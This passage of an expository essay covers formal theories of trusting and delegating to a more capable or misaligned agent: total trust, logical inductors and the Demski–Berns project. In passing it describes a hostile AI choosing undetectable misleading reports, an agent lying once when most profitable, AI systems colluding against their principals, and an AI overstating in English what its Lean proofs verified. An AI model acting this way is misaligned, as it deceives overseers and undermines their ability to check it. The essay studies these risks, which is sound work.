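The engineer now adopts the opinions the expert would have after learning what the expert's own opinions are. If Rosa were told that she had read the simulation correctly, she would be certain of it, so the contradiction disappears.

But the repair also permits deference to someone who is reliably wrong. Suppose instead that Rosa and Tom each put 80 per cent on the *other* having read the simulation correctly. Whoever is right then gives the truth a probability of only 20 per cent. New Reflection still holds, because either operator would become certain of the truth on learning who is right, just as the engineer would. Now suppose someone offers the engineer an even one-dollar bet on which operator is right, and she can pick a side herself or let the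 expert pick. The expert is whichever operator is right, and that operator bets on the other, so the expert always loses the dollar. The engineer would break even on average by picking a side herself. Dorst and colleagues call such an expert an *anti-expert*.

Like the perverse inductor that expected to price true sentences at zero and false ones at a dollar, the anti-expert passes the test of agreement on average. The engineer gives Rosa a 50 per cent chance of being right, and she expects the anti-expert's probability for this to be $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.5$. In the original example, where Rosa is 90 per cent sure of herself and Tom 80 per cent, the engineer expects the expert's probability to be $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$, not her own 0.5. Yet she should let that expert choose the side of the bet, because the expert will always choose correctly. So agreement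 on average is neither sufficient nor necessary for delegation.

### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues start from the decision instead. An option $O$ gives a payoff in each world. Let $S$ be the result of letting the expert choose, so that in each world $S$ pays whatever the expert's favourite option there pays. The present agent defers if, for every finite set of options and every option $O$ in it,

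$$\mathbb{E}_\pi(S) \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi(O).$$

In their phrase, she would give the expert power of attorney. She must choose before hearing the expert's opinion. If she could hear it first and then decide for herself, she would do at least as well as by deferring, but on Monday evening the operator has nothing to tell her yet.

Checking every possible decision is impractical, so they look for an equivalent condition on beliefs. They call it *total trust*. Let $X$ be any quantity, such as the peak water level or the profit from some gamble, and let $\mathbb{E}(X)$ be the expert's estimate of it, whatever that is. Then for every $X$ and every threshold $t$ that the expert's estimate might reach,

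$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big(X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t\big) \ge t.$$

If the engineer supposes that the expert expects the water to reach at least eight metres, she expects at least eight metres too. This condition has the same one-sided form as the self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues. Applying it to $-X$ shows that if she supposes the expert's estimate of $X$ is at most $t$, her own estimate is also at most $t$.

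Total trust gives the right result in both versions of the Rosa and Tom example. With the good judges, the expert is at least 90 per cent sure that Rosa is right only if she is. Given that the expert is this sure, the engineer is certain that Rosa is right, which meets total trust's requirement of at least 90 per cent. The anti-expert is at least 80 per cent sure that Rosa is right only if Tom is right. Given that the anti-expert is this sure, the engineer's probability that Rosa is right drops to zero, so total trust fails.

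The one-sided form also explains why modesty does no harm here. Learning an expert's exact opinions can tell the engineer something that the expert didn't know and would have wanted to take into account. Learning only that the expert's estimate is high also gives the engineer new information, but Dorst and colleagues argue that this information should either raise the expert's own estimate or leave it unchanged.

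It matters that $X$ can be any quantity and not just the truth or falsity of a claim. Dorst had earlier conjectured that trust in the expert's probabilities for claims, including conditional probabilities, would be enough. Two of his co-authors, Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, found a counterexample by computer. It has three worlds, and the expert's opinions differ from one to the next:

| Whose probabilities | First world | Second world | Third world |
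|---|---|---|---|
| Present agent | 17% | 56% | 27% |
| Expert, if the first world is actual | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Expert, if the second world is actual | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Expert, if the third world is actual | 30% | 10% | 60% |

The present agent trusts this expert about every claim. But suppose she is offered a gamble that wins 29 in the first world, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. By her probabilities, it loses 0.26 on average. The expert calculates expected winnings of 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the world, and so accepts the gamble in all three. The agent knows this in advance, so she should decide for herself.

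### Why trust leads to delegation

Suppose the only options are to open the gates or keep them shut, and let $X$ be the payoff from opening minus the payoff from keeping them shut. The operator opens them if his estimate of $X$ is at least zero. By total trust with $t = 0$, the engineer expects opening to be at least as good given that he opens them, and keeping them shut to be at least as good given that he keeps them shut. Leaving the choice to him differs from locking the gates open only when he would keep them shut, and she expects his choice to be at least as good in that case. The same reasoning applies to locking them shut, so she expects to lose nothing by delegating.

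More options complicate the argument only because of modesty. Rosa may suspect that Tom is the expert and therefore think that some particular setting would beat whatever "the expert" picks. Dorst and colleagues handle this with a proof by contradiction. Suppose the engineer totally trusts the expert but expects some option $O$ to beat the expert's choice $S$. Then in at least one world that she thinks possible, the expert must also expect $O - S$ to be positive. Otherwise she would be certain that the expert's estimate of $O - S$ is zero or less, and total trust would make her own estimate zero or less too.

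Let $\alpha$ be the largest such expected advantage across all these worlds and options, and let $O^*$ be the option that has it. In any world where the expert expects $O^*$ to beat $S$ by $\alpha$, the expert must like $O^*$ best, because any option it liked more would have an advantage larger than $\alpha$. So the expert picks $O^*$ in that world, and $O^* - S$ is zero there. Conditional on the expert's estimate of $O^* - S$ being at least $\alpha$, the engineer's estimate is therefore zero. Since $\alpha$ is positive, this contradicts total trust. The argument assumes that the expert never has two equally good favourites, but a longer proof removes that assumption by adjusting the payoffs slightly.

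The reverse direction is simpler. If total trust fails, there is some $X$ and some $t$ such that the engineer's estimate of $X$, given that the expert's estimate is at least $t$, is below $t$. If the choice is between $X$ and a fixed payment just under $t$, the expert takes $X$ in exactly the cases where the engineer expects it to pay less than the fixed payment. The engineer should therefore take the fixed payment herself instead of letting the expert choose.

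Bookmakers like those in the earlier sections can also exploit failures of trust. Suppose the engineer resolves on Monday to adopt the anti-expert's opinions on Tuesday. On Monday a bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $1.90 if Rosa is right and loses 10 cents if Tom is. She considers the two equally likely to be right, so she takes it. On Tuesday he offers another bet, which loses $2 if Rosa is right and wins $2 if Tom is. If Rosa is right, the engineer is by then 80 per cent sure of Tom, so she accepts and loses $2. If Tom is right, she is 80 per cent sure of Rosa and declines. Either way, she loses 10 cents overall. Dorst and colleagues prove that a pair of bets like this exists exactly when total trust fails.

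The bookmaker can exploit her if she adopts bad opinions. But the bookmaker can't exploit her for ignoring the expert's good ones, because if she keeps her Monday probabilities, her opinions stay consistent and no set of bets guarantees her a loss.

### Trust and accuracy

Total trust is equivalent to a third condition, which concerns only accuracy. The present agent must expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if it gives people no incentive to misreport, so that everyone expects their own estimate to score better than any other fixed number. Squared error is one of infinitely many such measures. Dorst and colleagues prove this equivalence for each quantity separately. For example, the engineer totally trusts the operator about the peak water level if and only if she expects his estimate of it to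 be at least as accurate as hers on all of these measures.

*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari, 2023) gives a shorter proof for all quantities at once, using a measure of inaccuracy that is clearly linked to decisions. The measure treats a set of opinions as a policy for accepting and refusing gambles. Inaccuracy is the sum of the losses on gambles the policy wrongly accepts and the winnings it misses on gambles it wrongly refuses, weighted by how much each gamble counts. The engineer's score and the expert's can differ only on gambles that one of them would accept and the other refuse. If the engineer would refuse a gamble, total trust implies that, given that the expert accepts it, she assigns it an expected payoff of at least zero. She therefore expects the expert's acceptance to add no more to inaccuracy than her refusal would. The opposite case is similar, and adding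 up all the gambles gives the result.

One can also test for total trust directly from the probabilities. Each possible expert's opinions must be a weighted average of what that expert would think on learning that he or she was the expert and what the other possible experts think. The present agent's opinions must be an average of the possible experts' opinions. The good Rosa passes because the 90 per cent she gives herself lies between the 100 per cent she would reach if told she was right and the 20 per cent that Tom gives her. The anti-expert Rosa fails because she gives herself 20 per cent, which lies outside the range from Tom's 80 per cent to 100. The engineer passes because her 50 per cent lies between the good Rosa's 90 and the good Tom's 20. If she had been 95 per cent sure of Rosa before asking anyone, she would have been more confident than any possible expert, and could not have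 totally trusted them.

### Two overconfident experts

A better-informed expert can still be the wrong person to make some decisions. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a flood at 0.5. She knows from the operator's record that he says 0.9 half the time, and that a flood follows in 80 per cent of those cases. The other half of the time he says 0.1, and a flood follows in 20 per cent. He knows more than she does. Opening the gates early gains 1 if a flood comes and loses 6 if it doesn't, so it breaks even when the chance of a flood is 6/7, or about 0.86.

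When the operator says 0.9, he expects to gain $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 6 = 0.3$, and he opens the gates. The real average is

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 6 = -0.4.$$

With a probability of 0.5, the engineer would have kept them shut and lost nothing. Total trust fails because her probability, given that his is at least 0.9, is only 0.8.

He would still be the right person to make many other decisions. If opening early gained 1 or lost 1, the engineer's expected gain would be zero whether or not she opened early. The operator would open early on half the occasions and gain 0.6 on average each time he did. He does harm only when the break-even point falls between 0.8 and 0.9 or between 0.1 and 0.2. This is also why the accuracy condition has to cover every reasonable measure. His average squared error is 0.17 and hers is 0.25, so he is more accurate by that measure, but she would be more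 accurate by one that gave enough weight to the difference between 0.8 and 0.9.

An expert need not be free of overconfidence at every level. *Local Trust*, a LessWrong post based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, shows this with an example. Alice forecasts rain, and her record is as follows.

| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
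| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Without a forecast, the chance of rain is 40 per cent. Alice is overconfident when she says 75 per cent, and anyone who knows her record should then believe 70. But on the supposition that she says *at least* 75 per cent, the chance of rain is

$$\frac{\tfrac13 \times 0.7 + \tfrac1{15} \times 1}{\tfrac13 + \tfrac1{15}} = \frac{0.30}{0.40} = 0.75.$$

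That is exactly what total trust requires, and the other thresholds cause no difficulty.

A bet on rain that wins 28 or loses 72 breaks even when the chance of rain is 72 per cent. In a typical fifteen days, Alice says 75 per cent five times and accepts the bet each time, losing an average of 2 per bet, or 10 in all. She says 100 per cent once, accepts, and wins 28. Someone who let her decide would therefore gain 18, while someone relying on the 40 per cent figure would refuse every bet and gain nothing. This advantage shrinks to zero as the break-even point rises towards 75 per cent. Above 75 per cent, Alice bets only when she is certain of rain.

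Unlike the operator, Alice has a higher level of confidence at which she is always right. When she is 100 per cent confident, she accepts every bet she would accept at 75 per cent, and her winnings there make up for the losses. The operator's forecasts never go above 0.9, so nothing makes up for his mistakes at that level. He could earn total trust about floods without correcting those mistakes if half of his high forecasts, and half of his low ones, were instead certain and correct. A flood would then follow 90 per cent of his forecasts of 0.9 or more, and 10 per cent of his forecasts of 0.1 or less.

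Trust in Alice is *local* because it depends on restricting the decisions to bets on rain. Suppose someone offers the 28-to-72 bet only on days when Alice says exactly 75 per cent. She would accept it every time and lose 2 on average, with no gains from days when she is certain to offset the loss. So she is trustworthy about rain but not about combinations of rain and her own forecasts. Dorst and colleagues show that for an expert who has no doubt about being the expert, trust on every question amounts to Reflection. Trust on a limited question can be weaker than Reflection, even for such an expert.

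Most real deference is local, meaning limited to particular questions, and the theory of local deference is less complete. The two-option argument above covers any single bet on rain. For general decisions that depend on a limited question, Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that willingness to delegate implies trust, but they only conjectured the converse.

### When the expert wants something else

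All of this assumes that the engineer and the operator want the same things. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, a principal is unsure about an agent's beliefs and aims. The model also includes the agent's *reach*, meaning the actions available to it and the problems it will face. The agent chooses what it believes will best serve its aims, and the principal judges the result by her own beliefs and aims. She prefers to delegate if the agent's choice, averaged over the beliefs and aims she thinks it might have, is at least as good for her as her own choice.

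Delegating every problem requires the principal and the agent to have nearly identical aims. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal is willing to delegate every problem if and only if every agent she thinks possible shares every strict preference she would have between two acts after learning exactly what that agent believes and wants. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and aims.

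For any disagreement between the engineer and the operator, the proof constructs a decision that she would rather not delegate. Suppose that, on learning that the operator has a certain combination of beliefs and aims, the engineer would prefer setting $a$, but he would choose setting $b$. The constructed decision is a choice between two plans. If the operator has that combination, one plan calls for $a$ and the other for $b$. If he doesn't, both call for the same setting. An engineer who delegates this choice gets the setting she likes less in the only case where the plans differ. The theorem assumes that the possible decisions include choices like this, which depend on the operator's own state of mind. The bet offered only when Alice says exactly 75 per cent works the same way, and real delegations seldom include anything like it.

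With a narrower list, the principal can disagree with the agent about what to do and still be right to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues describe an agent who is far too cautious. The principal thinks rain is 50 per cent likely. The agent will say either 60 per cent, which would make her sure it will rain, or 40 per cent, which would make her sure it won't. If she heard "60 per cent", she would accept a bet on rain at nine-to-one odds that the agent would refuse. But she has to decide whether to delegate before she hears the forecast, and for every simple bet on rain, the agent's choices are at least as good as those she would make without it.

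For delegation in a particular setting, they weigh accuracy against aims with the kind of measure that Molinari uses. Let $\mu$ describe how likely each gamble is to come up, let $g_\omega$ be what a gamble $g$ pays the principal in world $\omega$, and let $D$ be a rule for accepting gambles. The expected cost of the rule's mistakes is

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mu}(D) = \sum_{\omega} \pi(\omega) \int_{\text{mistakes of } D \text{ in } \omega} |g_\omega| \, d\mu(g).$$

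If the principal and the agent would face the same gambles, the principal should delegate when the expected loss from the agent's decisions is no higher than from her own. It doesn't matter whether mistakes come from false beliefs or from aims that differ from hers.

In their simplest example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and the principal can open it and take the contents or leave it and get nothing. On her own, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Before choosing, her agent, Bob, learns one value that the box does *not* contain. He also has a private interest in the outcome. If the box is opened, he is equally likely to get 4 more than she does or 3 less. The table gives his choices.

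| Values Bob still thinks possible | Average for the principal | Bob with her aims | Bob with 4 extra | Bob with 3 less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 or 8 | 1.5 | opens | opens | leaves it |
| −5 or 3 | −1 | leaves it | opens | leaves it |
| 3 or 8 | 5.5 | opens | opens | opens |

The three rows are equally likely. If Bob shared her aims, delegating would bring her 2.33 on average, so his information is worth 0.33. With the extra 4, he opens every box and brings her 2, the same as if he knew nothing. With 3 less, he opens only when he has ruled out the −5, which brings her 1.83. Since she can't tell which Bob she has, she expects about 1.92 from delegating. She expects 2 from opening the box herself, so she should do that.

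If Bob had a smaller bias, anywhere between 1.5 less and 1 extra, he would make the same three choices as a Bob with her aims, and she should delegate. She still couldn't let him decide about *every* box, because a bias of half a unit extra would lead him to open one that loses her a quarter of a unit on average. Whether his aims are close enough to hers depends on how close the decisions she gives him are to the point where he would change his mind.

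Bob's knowledge helps the principal because his aims overlap with hers. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models an AI whose aims may not overlap with its designer's. The AI knows the true probabilities and wants either to help or to hurt its designer, who doesn't know which. It reports a set of probabilities, and the designer adopts the decision rule that looks best under that report. A hostile AI will use its perfect knowledge to choose the report that leads to the worst decision. The damage is limited because the AI must keep to reports that the designer considers possible, or be detected. *Friend or Foe* therefore examines how the designer should restrict the AI's information and discretion.

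The options available to an agent can matter more than its accuracy or its aims. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, the principal and Bob have the same beliefs and aims but face different boxes. She will face one of three, whose contents average 2, 0 and −1.67. She opens the first two and leaves the third, for an average of 0.67. Bob might face any of those three or two others that average 2.5 and 5, which brings his average to 1.9. She should delegate even if he charges a fee of up to 1.23. When the agent's gambles differ from the principal's, Herrmann and colleagues use a score that also credits gains. It penalises missed opportunities more heavily than a plain average of payoffs does, though both methods lead to the same decision in each of these two examples.

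An agent's wider control can also be a reason not to delegate to it. If the operator's control system also covered two unstable dams upstream, he might face a worse set of problems than the engineer would, and she could reasonably keep the decision about the gates even though she fully trusted his judgement and shared his aims.

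## Does the market force trust in a different, more capable agent?

Total trust describes what the engineer must believe about the operator before she hands him control of the gates, but experience may not lead her to believe it. The market forced her to trust her own later self, because an inductor that went on distrusting its later prices would lose money without limit. When the decision-maker is a different agent, such as the operator, trading moves her prices towards his forecasts only as far as his record justifies, and it may not move them at all on questions that never settle.

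To model the two people separately, we give each a logical inductor. Let $\mathbb{P}$ be the engineer's market and $\mathbb{Q}$ the operator's. She prices the question $\phi_n$ on day $n$, and he prices it on day $f(n)$, after more computation. His market is a program, so "his price for $\phi_n$ will be above 95 cents" is a sentence that her market can trade, like any other claim about what a program will output. The natural counterpart of the self-trust theorem puts his later price where her own used to be:

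$$\mathbb{E}^{\mathbb{P}}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{1}(\phi_n) \cdot \operatorname{Ind}_{\delta}(\mathbb{Q}_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p)\text{”}\big) \;\gtrsim_n\; p \cdot \mathbb{E}^{\mathbb{P}}_n\big(\text{“}\operatorname{Ind}_{\delta}(\mathbb{Q}_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p)\text{”}\big).$$

Roughly, if she supposes that he will give $\phi_n$ a probability above $p$, she gives it at least $p$. This is total trust restricted to one sequence of yes-or-no questions.

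### A trade that the trader cannot close

Suppose that on Monday a share of $\phi$ costs 55 cents in the engineer's market, and a claim paying the operator's Tuesday price costs 70 cents there. A trader who buys the share and sells the claim gains 15 cents. On Tuesday the trader can sell the share only at the engineer's price, but must pay the operator's price on the claim. If the engineer's price is still 55 cents and the operator's is 70, the trader loses the 15 cents and breaks even. The same gap could recur every week without anyone profiting from resale.

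The trader can instead keep the share until somebody finds out whether $\phi$ is true. Let $T$ be 1 if it is true and 0 if not, and let $q$ be the operator's price. The trader ends with

$$0.15 + T - q.$$

The trader loses 85 cents on a single trade if the operator was certain of $\phi$ and $\phi$ is false. Over many trades, the trader's average profit depends on how the operator's prices compare with the facts. Suppose the engineer's market predicts those prices correctly on average, so that they do average 70 cents when this trader acts.

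| How many of these questions turn out true | Operator's average error | Trader's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | none | gains 15 cents |
| 55% | 15 points too high | breaks even |
| 40% | 30 points too high | loses 15 cents |

The trader earns the full 15 cents only if the operator is unbiased on those occasions. In the middle row, the engineer's price was right and the operator's was wrong. In the bottom row, even the engineer's price was too high, and a trader who sold $\phi$ at 55 cents would push it further from the operator's. The operator's extra computing power gives traders a reason to move the engineer's price only if it makes him right more often.

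This trade also depends on somebody learning whether $\phi$ is true. The resale trade behind self-trust closed on day $f(n)$ even if $\phi$ never settled, so an inductor can trust its own later opinion on questions that nobody will ever answer. That argument does not extend to trust in another agent.

### When a good record is enough

The sketch below combines some of Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems about single inductors to show when the operator's record is good enough. The combined result is not one of their theorems.

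Suppose a contract is void unless the operator prices $\phi_n$ above 90 cents. If he does, the contract pays its holder 10 cents if $\phi_n$ is true and costs the holder 90 cents if $\phi_n$ is false. The holder breaks even if exactly nine in ten of these confident forecasts come true. The engineer trusts the operator at this threshold if her market values the contract at zero or more.

One of the theorems covers sequences of contracts like this. It concerns efficient rules for picking days on which to buy. The rules can depend on the engineer's prices, but they must be patient, making only a limited number of picks while earlier answers are outstanding. If the contracts pay at least zero on average in the long run under every such rule, then any amount by which her market values them below zero shrinks toward zero. Otherwise a trader could buy them whenever they were underpriced, wait for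 the answers, and keep the difference.

So her trust depends on whether at least 90 per cent of his forecasts above 90 cents come true on every selection of days that her traders could make.

Another of the theorems, applied to *his* market, shows that the average difference between his price and the truth tends to zero over any efficient selection of days, provided that each answer can be worked out before the next pick. The selection may depend on his own prices. It can therefore consist of the days that the engineer's rule would pick and on which his price is above 90 cents, as long as his traders have time to calculate what her rule would pick. His prices on those days exceed 90 cents and are right on average, so at least about nine in ten of the forecasts come true. The contracts then pay at least zero on average, and her market comes to trust him. The same reasoning applies to a quantity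 such as the peak water level, with a contract that pays the level minus a threshold.

Her trust in him depends on both markets. His traders keep his prices reliable, and her traders detect that reliability. If the operator is a person or a trained neural network rather than a logical inductor, nothing guarantees that he will be reliable. She will still learn to trust him if his record happens to be good on all those selections of days, and to discount him if it isn't.

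The argument assumes that the engineer's market can learn the operator's prices, that the questions settle soon enough to check him, and that he has time to see any patterns her traders use. It also assumes that his forecast doesn't change the answer, which matters when she moves from believing him to letting him act. As with self-trust, the conclusion holds only in the limit, and it gives no date by which she will trust him.

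### What fails without each assumption

If the engineer knows which program the operator runs, the deductive process will eventually prove what each of his prices was. But he may also use information that no axiom determines, such as a phone call from a village upstream. Her market can then learn his prices only if someone adds them to the list of established sentences. Otherwise the contract never pays, because nobody can establish whether his price was above 90 cents, and a trader that thinks highly of him cannot profit from being right. The trader could still lose 90 cents on every contract it buys, so with nine dollars to lose it can buy only ten. The engineer can therefore go on undervaluing him forever.

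Levine contrasts programs, which can be fully transparent to one another, with people, who rely on tone of voice and facial expression or on costlier devices such as contracts, treaties and audits. The sketch requires less than transparency, because her market needs only his outputs and the answers, and nobody has to understand how he produced those outputs. Levine's example of a trading program that outperforms a human trader, though even its creators can't explain its profits, could meet every condition above. Levine gives it as a warning that competition pushes people to delegate to technology they don't understand and leaves behind those who refuse. Programs that can read each other may also collude against the people they serve. One AI system's well-founded trust in another is therefore not necessarily good for the principals of either.

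Answers must also arrive before too many bets depend on them. Garrabrant and colleagues describe batches of sentences, each ten times larger than the last, starting with a single sentence. The sentences in each batch are all true if a particular distant digit of pi is even, and all false if it is odd. A forecaster who cannot compute the digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. If the seventh batch, a million sentences, turns out true, then at least 90 per cent of all the sentences so far are true, and the forecaster's prices have been at least 40 points too low on average. If the eighth batch, ten million sentences, then turns out false, at least 90 per cent of the total is false, and the prices have been at least 40 points too high. Anyone judging by the record would see large errors even though the forecaster did nothing wrong.

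On sequences like this, the theorems guarantee only that an inductor's average error keeps returning close to zero. It stays close to zero if a trader waits to learn whether each sentence is true before picking the next. The engineer has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If one weather system determines the outcome on fifty nights, fifty flood forecasts test the operator little more than one would.

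Even a perfectly calibrated operator may not deserve trust if he misses a pattern that the engineer can see. Suppose he gives a flood a 90 per cent chance on each of a hundred nights, and ninety floods follow. Twenty-five of those nights were frosty, and a gauge that his simulation relies on tends to freeze in frost. Floods came on 15 of the frosty nights and on all 75 of the others. The engineer's market has learned about the gauge, so on a frosty night it gives a flood only a 60 per cent chance, even conditional on his saying 90. Her traders can pick out the frosty nights, which his cannot, and the contracts lose money on those nights.

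With the earlier payoffs, where opening the gates early gains 1 if a flood comes and loses 6 if it doesn't, the operator opens them early on all hundred nights. He gains 75 on the mild nights and loses 45 on the frosty ones. If the engineer would never have opened early herself, she would gain 30 by letting him decide every night and 75 by letting him decide only on the mild ones.

He would be capable enough to rule this out if he could run her market, which is also a program. One can choose $f(n)$ late enough for his traders to recompute all of her prices up to day $n$ before he answers, and a function that counts those computing steps can serve as a deferral function. He can then see any pattern that her prices reveal. But this standard is demanding, because he must be able to reproduce everything she knew as well as know more. A successor with vastly more computing power can still fail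 it if some of what the present agent knows never reaches him. A later market can also run faster but detect fewer patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter time limit on traders has both effects.

The engineer can sometimes improve on the operator's opinion even when he sees everything she does. *Local Trust* gives an example in reply to a reader. You think an event is 50 per cent likely, and an expert will say either 60 or 40. The event always happens after a 60 and never after a 40. This expert is badly underconfident but easily passes the test of total trust, since you are certain of the event given a forecast of at least 60 per cent. If you had to hand over a bet before hearing the forecast, you should give it to the expert. But if you hear the forecast first, you should treat a 60 as 100 and a 40 as 0, and bet everything accordingly. Traders who see the operator's price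 in time will do the same, buying at 60 cents until the market price approaches a dollar. So when the engineer hears his opinion before she acts, she can learn from the market how to use it, which can be quite different from adopting it.

The theorems about averages do not address the problem of an operator with his own aims. MATS, in an account of Demski's research, points out that it is hard to generalise from observations of intelligent agents because they can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately. An operator could forecast honestly for a thousand nights and lie on the one night when lying would benefit him most. His long-run average would hardly change, and a theorem about limits holds despite any finite number of exceptions.

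The remaining assumption is that his opinion doesn't affect the answer. If he forecasts a flood and the crew abandons the sandbags because of it, their leaving may make the forecast come true. His record stays excellent and her market keeps trusting it, but his accuracy no longer shows that he should be the one to decide.

### Questions that never settle

Two logical inductors can disagree forever about questions that the deductive process never proves or refutes. Suppose the language contains a symbol $b$ for a yes-or-no claim about which the axioms imply nothing. Swapping $b$ and "not $b$" throughout any logical inductor gives a second market. The axioms treat $b$ and "not $b$" alike, so a trader that exploited the second market could exploit the first by making the same swap in its orders. The second market is therefore also a logical inductor. If the first market's price for $b$ settles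 at 70 cents, the second's settles at 30 cents.

Even if an inductor's prices for the individual claims all approach 50 cents, where exchanging yes and no makes no difference, the exchange must change its limiting price for some combinations of them. With $n$ symbols there are $2^n$ patterns of yes and no, and in the limit their prices add up to one dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of "the first $n$ are all yes" stays above some fixed positive amount however large $n$ is. For large enough $n$ this is more than an equal share of the dollar, so some other pattern must cost less. Exchanging yes and no on the symbols where the two patterns differ gives a second inductor whose limiting price for "all yes" is lower than the first's.

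Each market is a program, so each learns to predict the other's prices. The engineer's market can correctly predict that the operator's price for $b$ is 30 cents and still keep its own at 70, and no trader in either market can make unlimited profit from the difference.

The disagreement can last even when the more capable agent is right. Suppose the engineer's market uses the axioms of Peano arithmetic and the operator's uses the stronger axioms of ZFC. The sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is a theorem of ZFC, so the operator's price for it tends to a dollar. Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes the sentence, and the engineer's price converges to something strictly between zero and a dollar. She can predict that he will be almost certain and remain unconvinced, because only her own deductive process can settle a question for her.

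Even if the operator has been right about ten thousand settled questions, nothing forces the engineer's prices to follow the operator's answer on a question that will never be settled, because a trader who bet on that answer would never be paid. The prices could still follow it, just as a person might trust the operator because of that record.

Traders can still enforce any connections that the axioms make between claims. Suppose the axioms imply that flooding one farm to save the town is permissible if and only if flooding another, identical farm is. A trader could then profit safely from any lasting gap between the prices of the two claims. Trading would make the engineer's and the operator's moral opinions each internally consistent, but the engineer and the operator could still disagree about whether flooding either farm is permissible.

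Many moral questions appear to be like this, since no simulation or measurement can show that a choice was right. One response is to let human judgement settle the bets. Suppose raters approve 90 out of 100 plans to flood farmland, but only 60 of the plans are justified. If the market pays out on approval, the price will converge to 90 cents, which matches the approval rate but is 30 cents too high as an estimate of how often the plans are justified. No trader can profit by correcting this error. Paying out on what people would approve after long reflection might reduce it, but somebody would have to find out what people would approve, and the price would still be an estimate of their approval rather than of what is justified.

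### The Demski and Berns project

Demski studies trust between inductors partly because of the problem of moral feedback. In *What comes with cheap math?* (2026), he connects the work to Learning Normativity, a research agenda on how people should give AI systems feedback on moral questions when they are themselves unsure of the answers. An AI system that treats the feedback as final learns to predict the raters, including their mistakes. If it instead treats the feedback as fallible evidence, it may at some point conclude that the raters were wrong, and they then need some basis for deciding whether to believe it. They cannot rely on its record of moral judgements, because they have only their own judgements to check that record against.

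Demski's other reason is the growth of AI capabilities. He and Anson Berns are studying when an inductor representing human progress can justifiably trust one representing AI progress. Demski hopes the answer will also give some idea of when recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would go well or badly.

This is a change of direction for him. One MATS description of his research starts with the simpler case of an agent trusting itself. Its preferred qualifications for applicants rank logical induction below updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what it now knows. In a description built around the two inductors, MATS says he has put aside perfecting decision theory to model something a little closer to what happens in leading AI laboratories. The agents in this model are "updateful",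 meaning that they act on their current beliefs.

Demski bases a criterion of trustworthiness on the results of Dorst and colleagues, translated into logical induction. Demski also draws on Herrmann and colleagues' extension of those results to misaligned agents and on an unpublished paper, *Margins of Misalignment*. The post does not write out the criterion. A direct translation of total trust would replace the present agent's probabilities with one market's prices and the expert's probabilities with another market's prices. It would also require the inequalities to hold in the limit, as in the formula for the engineer and the operator.

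Demski and Berns then use the criterion to test specific proposals for building a trustworthy system. Demski has concentrated on positive results and Berns on negative ones. The post contains no theorems of either kind. It links to a folder of AI chats, summaries, meeting recordings and unfinished notes. Demski released the folder so that others could join in, but warned that some of the material is probably unreliable.

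The warning is there because of how the work was done. Over about two months, Demski developed most of the mathematics in conversation with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8, and occasionally asked OpenAI's GPT 5.5 for a second opinion. He had Claude check everything in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. But when he published the post, he had not read the Lean proofs, or even the formal statements of the theorems. He read the informal proofs as he would read any mathematics paper, and asked the AI whether the formal versions matched them. Several times, he discovered large gaps this way between what the AI had claimed in English and what Lean had verified, and he expects more.

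A proof that Lean accepts establishes the formal statement it was given, but that statement may be weaker than the advertised one, perhaps because somebody added an assumption to make the proof work. For trust between two agents, much depends on the assumptions. A theorem that one inductor trusts another "whenever the second is unbiased on every selection the first can make" would be correct and could be quite hard to prove, but it wouldn't show whether any real AI system is unbiased in that way. Demski lists three other things a person has to judge: whether the written explanations fit the formal statements, whether they capture the ideas he had in mind, and whether those ideas fit reality. He was going through the results one at a time and rewriting them himself, and thought a rough draft would take at least a few more weeks.

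He also names gaps that would remain even if every result were correct. The agents in the model "two-box", a term from Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. A two-boxer takes both because the contents are already fixed, and so usually finds the closed box empty. An agent that reasons this way may handle a more capable partner badly if that partner can predict it. The model also leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies and updatelessness. Without updatelessness, it cannot represent an agent that keeps to an earlier plan because the plan was worth committing to.

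The last gap he names is that the scheme addresses only *outer alignment*, the problem of specifying the right target for an AI system. Getting training to produce a system that pursues that target is a separate problem, called *inner alignment*. In the dam example, a complete theory of this kind would tell the engineer what sort of operator deserves to control the gates, but she would still have to find out whether the person who arrives on Tuesday is that sort.

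## Can the present agent set a plan for a successor that will know more?

The engineer has promised the repair crew that the gates will stay shut until noon, but even an operator of exactly the right sort may break that promise. Better information won't stop him, because his up-to-date view of the costs and benefits is what leads him to open the gates. She needs to make a plan on Monday that still governs how he acts on what he knows on Tuesday.

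### Paying for an outcome that did not happen

Decision theorists isolate this problem in a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives the following version. Omega, a being that can predict you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. You know these rules. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $10.

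Paying now gains you nothing. But suppose you had chosen a *policy* before the toss, meaning a complete rule saying which action follows each possible observation. If heads has probability $h$, the policy of paying when asked is worth

$$-10h + 100(1-h) = 100 - 110h.$$

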